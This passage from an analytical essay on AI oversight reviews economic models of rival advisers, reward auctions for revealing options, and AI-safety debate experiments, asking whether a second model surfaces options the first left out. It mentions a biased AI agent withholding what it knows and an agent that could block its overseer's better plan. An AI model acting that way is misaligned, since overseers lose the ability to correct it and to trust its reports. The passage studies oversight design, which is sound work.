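Elections offer a similar case, since voters may not think of every issue. Schipper and Woo (2018), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, model candidates who compete for such voters. They show that if candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election turns out as if every voter knew all the issues and where the candidates stood on them. This result can fail when voters are less able to reason about why a candidate is telling them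 something, but allowing candidates to attack each other restores it. That suggests having a second AI system criticise the first one's proposal as well as make its own.

These results are theoretical, and a second adviser doesn't always help in practice. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which advisers could misreport their information at a cost to themselves. Decision-makers who heard from two equally well-informed advisers with opposite interests made no better decisions than those who heard from one. The experiment tested false reports rather than hidden options, so it doesn't directly contradict the models.

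### Paying for the missing option

If rivalry alone doesn't give anyone a reason to speak up, the person in charge could pay for new options. Pram and Schipper design an auction in which several contractors bid for a project that nobody has fully specified. The contractors first describe the project as they see it. A mediator then shares every consideration raised with all of them, and they can revise their descriptions until nobody has anything to add.

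The lowest bidder gets the job at the second-lowest price. If one contractor alone was the first to raise every item on the final shared list, the buyer also pays that contractor a reward, even if they lose the auction. A contractor who knows about the bomb by the railway station therefore gains by mentioning it.

A company could use a similar reward when training AI systems, giving a second model credit when it names a serious option the first one left out. The company would need some way to judge which options are serious, or the second model would earn credit for adding weak ones.

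Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, considers how to get a single expert to speak up by protecting her interests instead of paying her. In one example, an investor's current plan is worth 3 to him and 2 to his broker. The broker knows something that would let him write a better plan, but he would then choose one worth 5 to him and only 1 to her, so she says nothing. If he promises to change the plan only with her consent, she can safely speak up, and they can agree on a plan worth 4 to him and 3 to her. Piermont proves that any scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything voluntarily is equivalent to a series of such promises.

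This arrangement would be uncomfortable for AI oversight, since the agent could hold its overseer to a worse plan by refusing consent to a better one. Overseers need to be able to stop an agent whether or not it agrees. But Piermont's result implies that if they keep that power, they can't always count on a biased agent to volunteer everything it knows, which gives them another reason to look for options from other sources.

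### AI debate

The best-known proposal for using a rival AI system is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do decides which one made the better case. The hope is that it is harder to defend a false answer than to expose it. The second system gives the overseer a foil and argues for it.

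Experiments have found that debate can help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. When two human experts who had read the story argued for different answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, the judges were right 74% of the time.

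In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

In both experiments, the judge chose between two answers from a reading test, one of which was correct. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so no debater had to think of the right answer or could have left it out. The results are good evidence that debate helps people compare two given alternatives, but they don't show whether it would reveal a missing one.

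In one part of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a debater could choose which answer to defend, and its opponent argued for the other. Judges accepted wrong answers less often than when a single model argued for an answer it had chosen. But the debater could choose only between two answers that the researchers had supplied.

Today's models are much more capable than those in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, and probably know more of the options in most fields. But better debaters wouldn't fix the problem with the design. Suppose the overseer sets up a debate between migrating tonight and migrating on Sunday. One model brings up the billing job, the other brings up the two engineers on duty, and she makes a better choice between the two nights. Neither model mentions the log files, because doing so wouldn't help it win.

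She could instead let the second model argue for any alternative. It would then have a reason to mention the log files if it expected her to find them convincing. But it would also have a reason to pick whichever alternative was easiest to convince her of, which might not be the best one.

### If both models leave out the same option

The economic models of competition mostly assume that the rivals know all the options. The 2022 model of financial advisers does, and so does Filiz-Ozbay's model of insurers. Pram and Schipper don't assume this, so their result is weaker. Their auction finds the best outcome given everything that at least one participant has thought of. If no contractor has thought of the bomb, it won't appear on the shared list, and nobody will earn a reward for it.

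How much a second model helps therefore depends on whether it overlooks different options from the first. Suppose each model misses the best option in 40% of tasks. If their omissions are unrelated, both will miss it in only 16% of tasks. If the second model misses it whenever the first does, both will miss it in 40% of tasks, and the second model adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook nearly the same options. Models from different companies may also overlook some of the same options, because developers train them on much of the same text.

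The overseer can reduce the overlap by having the second model list its options before it sees the first model's proposal. Working separately likewise helped Gettys's students more than discussion did. She could also give the second model a different question, such as how to free space on the old machine, instead of asking it to criticise the migration.

If two systems leave out the same option, an overseer may be less likely to notice after a debate between them than after a single proposal. Having watched two capable systems attack each other's plans, the overseer could easily assume that any serious option would have come up. The mechanics in Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment underestimated how much was missing from a diagram even without a debate to suggest that it was complete.

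Researchers could measure this with tasks for which experts have already identified the best option. They would give two models each task without candidate answers, then record how often neither named that option and how confident the judges were when that happened.
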